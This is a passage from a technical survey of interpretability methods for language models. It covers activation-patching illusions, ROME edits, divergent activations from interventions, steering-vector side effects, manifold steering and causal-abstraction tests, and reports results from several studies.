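| x₃ only | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The coordinate x₁ differs between the two inputs but is *causally disconnected*, meaning that no value of it changes the output. The coordinate x₂ is *dormant*, meaning that the output would respond to it but it is 0 on every input. Patching either one alone therefore doesn't change the output. When the patch combines them, the difference in x₁ determines how far to move along v, and half of that movement goes into x₂. This activates a dormant pathway and produces a hidden vector that no input to this network could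 produce.

An experimenter who saw only the outputs could not tell the last two rows of the table apart. Makelov and colleagues call the last row an "interpretability illusion" because the patch seems to reveal a variable that the network uses but actually creates one.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Real MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect the rest of the model. These dimensions form the *nullspace* of the down-projection. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split any direction into a part inside the nullspace and a connected part outside it, and test whether patching along the connected part alone still worked.

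Their first demonstration used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small relies on information about which of two names came first. To find a direction that carries this information, they used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They searched in the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. Earlier work had found that this MLP played no significant part in the task. For comparison, they also searched in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured success as the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

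| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the entire activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The toy network shows how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. If the MLP supplies x₁ and x₂, and x₃ bypasses it in the residual stream, then patching x₁ and x₂ together gives (1, 0, −1). The output stays at −1 because x₂ is 0 on any real source prompt. A patch along the diagonal changes x₂, and therefore the output.

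The residual-stream direction behaved as a real carrier should, with similar results in three of the four rows. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the model, so "connected part" here means the part that the name-moving heads can read.

Makelov and colleagues tested every direction on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so memorised examples don't explain the MLP result. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in its activations, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction therefore can't reflect something the MLP learned in training.

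Their second demonstration used facts in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they searched for a single direction in an MLP's activations that they could patch to change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They found such directions, but patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output did not change the answer, and patching the whole MLP activation barely affected it.

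### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

A ROME edit and a push along one direction, v, change an MLP's output in nearly the same way. Each adds a fixed vector, scaled in the edit by how strongly the input matches the subject's key and in the push by how far the activation lies along v. Makelov and colleagues took edits from CounterFact and constructed the one-direction intervention that best imitated each edit. The two agreed closely in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When the researchers removed the disconnected part from the directions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

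This suggests why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at almost every layer. A ROME edit needs the MLP's activations to distinguish the subject, and its output to be able to push the residual stream towards the new answer. An MLP between the place where the model represents the subject and the place where it reads off the answer probably meets both conditions, because its inputs, and so its activations, differ between subjects, and its down-projection can write in any direction. The layer doesn't need to have stored the old fact to meet either condition.

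A dormant pathway works for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but editing the answer this way doesn't show that the fact was stored there. The explanation is also approximate in places. The imitation is not strictly a patch, because its direction need not have length 1 and its target doesn't come from a source prompt. Makelov and colleagues judged the match by the rewrite score and the total disturbance to the MLP's output, but did not check whether the two interventions affect related facts in the same way. They also used GPT-2 XL, while the main experiment by Hase and colleagues used GPT-J.

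### Checking a direction

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions at a bottleneck, especially the residual stream. Everything the earlier layers have computed at a token position must pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch the way x₃ did. They also advise against relying on the final output alone.

Their own tests include quick ways to expose a direction like the one in the layer-8 MLP: patching along the connected part, then patching the whole component, and plotting how widely ordinary prompts spread along each part of the direction. In the MLP, prompts with the two name orders separated clearly along the disconnected part and much less along the part that affects the output.

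A stronger check is to identify which parts of the network write to the direction and which parts read it. The known position-signal heads wrote to the residual-stream direction found by the search. To check the reading side, the researchers calculated the direction to which the name-moving heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the direction from the search was about 0.78, whereas two random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Such checks require already knowing a lot about the circuit, as researchers did for this task but seldom do for a new one.

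### Whether it is an illusion

The group that developed distributed alignment search disagreed with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that patches can behave as described, but they reject the word "illusion" and consider these cases discoveries about how networks represent information.

They mainly argue that the test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, x₃ is supposed to be the genuine carrier, with direction (0, 0, 1). But the output responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1), so x₃ splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Putting the connected part into the patching formula moves the output from −1 to only −0.6, a fifth of the way to the source's answer, so x₃ is also illusory by this standard.

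The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but the connected part is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it would make the failure worse, but when the patch is worked through, rescaling moves the output all the way to 1, and x₃ passes. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because its connected part also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail, so the test cannot separate them in a network with a single output. It has a better chance in GPT-2 small, where an MLP outputs 768 numbers and the connected parts of two directions can differ.

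Their more general point holds despite the arithmetic. Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs and earlier layers produce, and nothing requires those directions to be orthogonal to the nullspace of the next matrix. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which is not in itself a fault.

There is also another way to describe the toy network. Its output can be written as

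x₃ + 2x₂ = x₃ + (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)

On any natural input, all three terms on the right have size x, so the network computes x + x − x. In this view, x₁ + x₂ carries the input to the output, and x₁ − x₂ cancels it. A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the sum but not the difference, which breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues regard this as a network that copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that calling one coordinate of the toy network real and another dormant depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

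The disagreement is about whether two signals that always cancel count as part of how a model works. Makelov and colleagues think they don't in GPT-2. By their argument, nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would contain such a pair, even an MLP with random weights, and it would be strange if all of them took part in the task. They also rely on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units, since an analyst who could mix their activations freely could make the suspect direction look as natural as any other. They defend this separation by pointing out that heads and MLPs have tended to do different jobs in the circuits studied so far. That makes it a reasonable preference but doesn't prove it is right, and they admit that they have no definition of the true explanation to appeal to.

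The two sides also interpret the results differently. Patching along the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues expect a good direction to change most answers, so they conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. They note that a patch can remove about half of the logit difference while lowering the probability of the right name only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got similar switch rates, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Both groups therefore agree that the layer-8 MLP contributes almost no information about name order. They disagree about whether the search found a misleading direction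 or simply failed to find a relevant one.

The objection to the second demonstration is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could pass such a test by forcing one answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. This weakens the patches as evidence about how GPT-2 XL represents facts in general. It matters less for the comparison with ROME, because a ROME edit is also fitted to one fact at a time.

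The label makes little difference to the choice of experiment. With either label, the successful patch does not identify the mechanism the model normally uses, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the case as a counterexample.

### Facts that take several paths

Searching for a fact's location in a model assumes that the fact has one. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this assumption in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

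They first looked for the layer at which the model has finished processing the subject. They took the activation at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and held it at that value through all the later layers, which clamps the whole token position. If the model still answered "German", it needed no further processing at that position. On average, this point came after about 5 of Llama's 32 layers and 8 of Qwen's 36.

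Then they looked for layers the model could do without. They passed Merkel's representation through only a chosen set of layers, and gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the skipped layers were not needed. They continued until they could not remove another layer from the path. Retrieving the fact usually took more than one layer. Counting the embedding as a step, the paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. A third of Llama's paths and over three-quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

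When the search continued into deeper layers, it found a different sufficient path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended on average at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between locating and editing. If a subject's representation has to go through several stages, an edit can succeed by changing any stage that the answer depends on, whether or not the fact comes from that stage. This explanation is compatible with the one based on dormant pathways.

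But the researchers found these alternative paths by forcing the computation out of its usual course, and they say it is unclear whether the models use these deeper layers on ordinary runs. The direction in the toy network raises the same doubt. The location of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers used copies of Merkel's own most recent representation instead of the misleading Bill Gates activations, Llama's alternative paths ended at about layer 18 rather than 14, though their length hardly changed.

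A study of individual neurons gives evidence closer to how a model normally operates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds to the output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its column of the down-projection, so researchers can check which words that vector promotes. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

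Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they conclude that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths. One neuron in layer 28 adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

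That neuron supplies a name that both answers need, and other neurons help determine when the name is appropriate, so it would be odd to say that either fact is stored there. Switching it off might weaken both answers without removing either. A search for the single site of a fact is therefore likely to find whichever contribution the method favours. Causal tracing favours activations that can restore the answer on their own after the subject has been corrupted, while ROME favours places where a new signal can outweigh all the old ones. When several paths contribute to the answer, there is no reason to expect these places to be the same.

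An edit at one site may also leave the old fact intact on the other paths. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information needed to produce it.

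## Interventions outside the natural range of activations

In GPT-2, a patch along a direction found by deliberate search could change the model's answer by creating activations that no ordinary prompt produces. Even without such a search, any experiment that changes one part of an activation and leaves the rest alone may create a state the model never reaches by itself. The result then shows how the model responds to that state, which may differ from how it normally works.

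### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation *divergent* if an intervention has moved it outside the set that ordinary inputs produce. Their simplest example uses two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One natural point lies at the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). If we patch the first coordinate of the right-hand point into the top one, we get c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

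√(r² + r²) = r√2

That is about 41% further out than any natural point. Each coordinate's value occurs naturally, but the two never occur together.

Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. In such a box the coordinates vary independently, so every combination of natural values is natural. Any other convex shape is missing some combinations, and enough patches will produce one of them. Keeping a clamped feature within its natural range therefore doesn't guarantee a natural activation, because the feature may normally vary with others that the clamp leaves unchanged.

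An unnatural combination of activations can also produce the result an experimenter hoped for. This happened in the toy network where a patch upset the balance between two signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues construct a similar case by patching a single coordinate, but they consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

To check whether divergence occurs in practice, they tested three common methods on Llama-based language models: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. They compared natural and altered activations using the *Earth Mover's Distance*, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The SAE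 result does not apply directly to the clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues added the SAE's error back.

### When divergence matters

Grant and colleagues stress that divergence does not by itself invalidate an experiment. If the change lies entirely in the nullspace of the next layer's weights, that layer's output stays the same. Divergence can also be harmless when a later layer uses only coarse information about a value, such as its sign. Changing a coordinate from 5 to 2 may then create an unfamiliar combination of values, but it will not affect the output.

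Whether divergence is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

Divergence from natural activations becomes harmful when it activates a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. The network adds three hidden units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of natural activation. They tried to turn class B activations into class A activations by adding the difference between the class averages, as many steering experiments do.

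| Input to the network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both kinds of altered input to class A, and the scores alone would not show that it does so through different units. The first kind relies on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second relies on unit 1, as some natural members of class A do.

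As further evidence, Grant and colleagues move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, and the score falls to 0. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A activations, and it scores 0 even though both of them belong to class A. An average of natural activations can be unnatural. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence that the intervention worked through an unusual pathway.

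A divergent activation may also pass every test but fail in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value supplied by another part of the model. The altered activation that uses unit 3 leads to the answer A when the context value is below 0.75 and to C when it is above, whereas the natural activations lead to C only above 1.25. An experimenter whose prompts all had low context values would therefore miss the problem. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

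### Training interventions to stay close

Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn what to patch, such as distributed alignment search. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training for producing unusual activations. For each patched activation ĥ, they find natural activations that already have the intended values of the relevant variables, and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

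½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

which is smallest when the patched activation equals the target. A weight determines how much the penalty counts against success at changing behaviour.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without reducing the success rate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the researchers applied a modified penalty only to the dimensions that carry the variables. Training on this penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007 along those dimensions, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour alone, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time. The benefit appeared when the researchers applied the learned directions to classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on these new classes.

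The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. They also say that reducing divergence does not guarantee that dormant pathways stay inactive. The method needs natural examples with known values of each variable, which researchers can generate for a synthetic task but often lack for a concept such as honesty. The target is an average, so it may also be unnatural, as the average was in the network with three hidden units.

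### Whether later layers correct the change

A model might limit the damage by moving unusual activations back towards familiar ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence for this in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones, passed both through part of the model, and measured how much each vector's length changed. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while artificial ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the layer that best separated the two groups, a random natural activation grew more than a random artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. Matching these averages and correlations is therefore not enough to make an activation natural.

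As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model moves them into *basins*, regions in which later layers reduce the differences between nearby activations. This would help explain why steered models often still write fluently. But the evidence is indirect, since an activation can grow at a natural rate without containing the information it would have on an ordinary run.

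Later layers may also correct an activation without returning it to where it started. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving the activation at just one token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin produced 4% more Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength. If this account is right, a clamp that produces an unnatural activation may still have a lasting effect because later layers move the activation into a different natural region.

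### Steering vectors many times larger than natural changes

Distance from natural activations matters most if an intervention can't succeed without it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by comparing steering with the change a model makes by itself.

The prompts contained ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. A shuffled version paired the same inputs with the wrong outputs, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers built a steering vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 correct prompts. Adding this vector at one layer, at the final token of a shuffled prompt, restored much of the correct behaviour.

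The vector may recreate the internal state that a correct prompt produces. If so, transplanting the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer and token should also restore the behaviour, as should scaling the steering vector down to the size of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

Shih and colleagues measured each effect as the rise in the log-odds of the right answer over an alternative. They divided this by the rise from a reference intervention, which replaced the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer. They used 64 new prompts per model, and the task was conversion to the past tense in Qwen and translation into Spanish in Llama.

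| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural difference between the prompts' activations had a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors that worked had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which are 77 and 26 times as large. In these two cases, steering worked only with a change far larger than the natural difference, so it can't have worked by reproducing the correct prompt's activation at that point.

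This leaves open where the model represents the task. The transplant changed only the final token at one layer, and later attention heads could still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The model may also assemble the relevant state later, or spread it over several positions. The reference intervention does not help locate that state, because it replaces the last layer's output at the final token, which fixes the prediction regardless of earlier computation. The reference gain is therefore the difference between the answers to the two prompts. Shih and colleagues also chose tasks and layers where steering was strong, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

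In Llama, none of the other directions tested at the same length had a normalised effect above 0.085, so the direction of the steering vector clearly mattered. In Qwen, a random direction of the same length had an effect of 0.175, but three directions built from related prompts or another task had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than that of the intended vector. There is therefore little reason to think that the Qwen vector stands specifically for the past tense.

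Further tests across two models and four word tasks suggest that the vector does not create a self-sustaining state. When the researchers added it at the usual layer and subtracted it soon afterwards, the task-specific effect disappeared. They also kept a task the same but changed which output labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse to match them, so part of it was a push towards particular words regardless of what they now meant.

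### An edit that the model computes from

A different experiment by Shih and colleagues is an example of stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write down the new state after each one. Part of the state was easy to work out from the moves, but one hidden bit also depended on their order. They could then change the internal representation of that bit at the token where the model had written it, without changing the text.

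Suppose the written state is s, the edit changes the internal state to s̃, and the next move is m. If the model uses the edit, it should write the result of applying m to s̃ rather than to s. Shih and colleagues made the edit by adding the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to 16 dimensions. In cases where the two results differ, the model's next hidden bit matched the result for s̃ 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. With edits restricted to 16 random dimensions, it matched only about 2% of the time.

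The edit might still have been pushing the model towards a particular answer, so the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answer changed accordingly. In another test, they inserted an activation from a real run in which the hidden bit had the edited value but a different move came next. If the activation had carried that run's continuation, the model would have repeated it. Under the first set of rules, the model did so only 20% of the time and followed the current move the other 80%. Experiments on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

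Here the intervention changed a variable that the model then used in a computation. That supports a much stronger conclusion than a changed answer alone would, because the effect of the edit depended on the next move as the rules required. The experiment worked because the researchers knew those rules and had trained the model to write down each state. We have no such rules for a deception or refusal feature, so it is harder to say what a model should do next if it is using the altered value.

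When Shih and colleagues applied the averaged attention-head method to the same task, it produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases under the first set of rules. This success rate is not far from the edit's 80%, but the steering change was 2.19 times as large, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the state. The steering vector does not set the state directly, though later layers might convert it into the relevant state.

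### What happens as strength increases

If steering needs large changes, its side effects should grow with its strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Steering Works*. They paired each prompt with two prepared answers that differ in the target concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. *Preference* is how much more probable the answer containing the concept is than the other answer. *Utility* is the combined probability of both answers, which falls when the model becomes more likely to write something incoherent or irrelevant instead.

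At low strengths, preference rose roughly in proportion to strength and utility stayed near its maximum. At higher strengths, preference levelled off and utility declined. Xu and colleagues attribute both changes to activations leaving the region that later layers can process reliably. Curves based on this idea fit most of the measurements with R² above 0.95. However, Xu and colleagues assume that such a region exists and do not measure the distance to it. Their formula also has several adjustable parameters, so the good fit does not rule out other explanations.

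### One direction with several effects

Changing the strength of an intervention can change the kind of effect it has, even before the model becomes incoherent. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to give the response a negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third.

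These results contradict two common ideas about directions. According to *intensity as scaling*, a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same concept. According to *composition as addition*, the sum of two vectors represents both concepts.

It is easy to see how a network could break both rules. Suppose a is the amount of some direction in an activation, and later neurons add the following to the scores for two behaviours:

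A = ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 3)

B = ReLU(a − 3)

Increasing the strength a from 2 to 5 lowers A's score from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 0 to 2, so one behaviour replaces another. Likewise, a neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5) is inactive when only one of two directions has strength 1, but active when both do.

One objection to Hewitt's vectors is that they are artificial. He found them by gradient descent, adjusting them until they had the desired effects, so they may not correspond to any concept the model uses, whereas an SAE feature or a difference between averages comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call those directions more natural. He argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He accepts that some definition of "natural" may exclude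 his examples, and invites anyone who considers the distinction essential to propose one.

Distance from natural activations does not separate the methods as neatly as the objection requires. Grant and colleagues found that adding differences between averages and reconstructing activations with an SAE both produce activations that diverge from natural ones. Pushing an SAE feature to ten times its maximum does not produce a natural state, even if the feature comes from natural data.

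The objection is stronger when it concerns how common such vectors are, because Hewitt's experiments show only that vectors with several effects exist. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, at least in some contexts, but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule. A label confirmed by clamping at one strength may therefore be wrong at another. An experimenter who raises a feature to five times its maximum and sees the expected behaviour still has to test what smaller values do.

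Some evidence also suggests that steering vectors and SAE features capture different things. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If the vectors represented their concepts, the features labelled with those concepts should have been prominent. They were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The steering vectors, the SAE or the labels could be at fault, but a vector did not have to contain the feature with the matching label to change behaviour.

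### Steering along the natural surface

Another approach is to move activations only through regions that natural activations occupy, instead of along straight lines. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) call this *manifold steering* in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface that can bend through a space with many more dimensions.

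Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. The seven points formed a loop in calendar order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the model's activation with successive points along this curve. For comparison, they also used points along the straight line between the same two days.

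The straight line can pass far from any natural activation. If the days lay evenly on a circle of radius r, Monday and Thursday would be about 154° apart, and the midpoint between them would lie at

r cos(77°) ≈ 0.22r

from the centre. Grant and colleagues' patch landed outside a disc, whereas this path cuts through the empty middle of a ring, where no day is much closer than the others. As the researchers moved along straight lines, the model's probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday.

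Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without intervention, and measured how far steering took the output from it. For two distributions p and q over the possible answers, they used the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the distributions are identical. The table adds up this distance along each steering path, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

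| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to natural behaviour. The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve. Although they targeted only the output, the paths they found resembled the curve of natural activations more than the straight line did. For the days of the week, the match had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

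In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a side effect of straight-line steering that is easier to interpret. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. They then tried to move its predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by steering in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. The mean moved as intended, but the spread also became much larger. Following the curve of natural activations moved the mean and largely preserved the spread. An experimenter who measured only the mean would have judged both interventions successful and missed that straight-line steering also made the model's predictions less certain.

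Manifold steering also worked on more complicated shapes. When Wurgaft and colleagues taught a language model an arbitrary grid of words through examples in the prompt, they could move its predictions along either axis of the grid with little effect on the other. In a model trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump to the destination.

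Both routes in these experiments start and end at the same average activations, which are already natural, so the curve's advantage lies in the intermediate steps. Layer 28 is near the end of the 32-layer model, so activations there may match outputs more closely than they would in earlier layers. An activation that is natural on its own may also be unusual alongside the rest of the prompt, for example when the researchers insert a typical Thursday activation after a question whose answer is Monday.

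To use the method, an experimenter must know in advance how the values of a concept are arranged. Days and ages have an obvious order, but nobody knows the right shape for abstract behaviours such as refusal or flattery, which Wurgaft and colleagues have yet to test. The method also cannot reproduce the most dramatic clamping experiments, such as the one that made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, because they used extreme values and the method is limited to a curve fitted to natural activations.

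## Swapping one concept for another in the middle of reasoning

When Shih and colleagues edited the state that a model was tracking, they could work out from the rules of the task exactly what the model should write next. Some ordinary questions allow the same kind of test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model could first work out that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. If so, replacing "spider" with "ant" between the two steps should change the answer to 6, and the test fails if the model merely starts writing about ants.

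### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and specifies how to read the variable's value from that part's activations. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if interventions on the network have the results the algorithm predicts.

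The main test is the *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a network this is activation patching, with the expected result calculated from a proposed algorithm. Suppose the task is to compute a × b + c, and the proposed algorithm first finds the product P = a × b and then adds c. For the input 2 × 3 + 4, P is 6 and the answer is 10. For 5 × 4 + 1, P is 20 and the answer is 21. Using the second value of P in the first calculation gives 20 + 4 = 24. The experimenter patches the part of the network assigned to P and checks whether the network outputs 24. Neither input has that answer, so an output of 24 can't be explained by the patch having no effect or by the second input's answer being carried over.

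Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer / pairs tested

A variable can be spread across neurons that also encode other variables. The experimenter can then transform the activations into new coordinates and patch one of these coordinates, as distributed alignment search does. Most studies use linear transformations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) objects that a sufficiently flexible transformation can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

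A flexible translation can compute a value that the network hasn't computed yet. Suppose the activations at an early layer are just the inputs (a, b, c), so the network has not multiplied anything. The translation can still read off P by computing a × b. To set P to 20 in the first calculation, it can leave a at 2 and change b to 10. The later layers then compute 2 × 10 + 4 = 24, and the test succeeds even though the network hasn't found the product at that layer. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents P, unless something limits the translation. The result is more convincing if the experimenter fixes the translation before choosing the test questions.

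### Texas, California and planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes swapping intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", applying the original request for a capital to the new state.

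The same study found that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the start of the second line. Suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit", which also rhymed, and inserting "green" made it end the line with "green".

These experiments relied on attribution graphs, each of which maps the features active in a single prompt. Repeating the same test on many prompts to measure how often it succeeds is therefore laborious.

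### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed a method that uses the same directions for every prompt, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published their paper on it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in July 2026.

Their *Jacobian lens* assigns a direction at each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation slightly along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at that point or later in the text. To find the directions, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream h at position t affects the final layer's residual stream at the same position and at every later position t′. The matrix of these rates of change is called a *Jacobian*. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

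J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The model's output matrix W turns a final-layer vector into a score for each token, so each row of the product WJ is the direction for one token. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the words that the activation makes the model most disposed to write.

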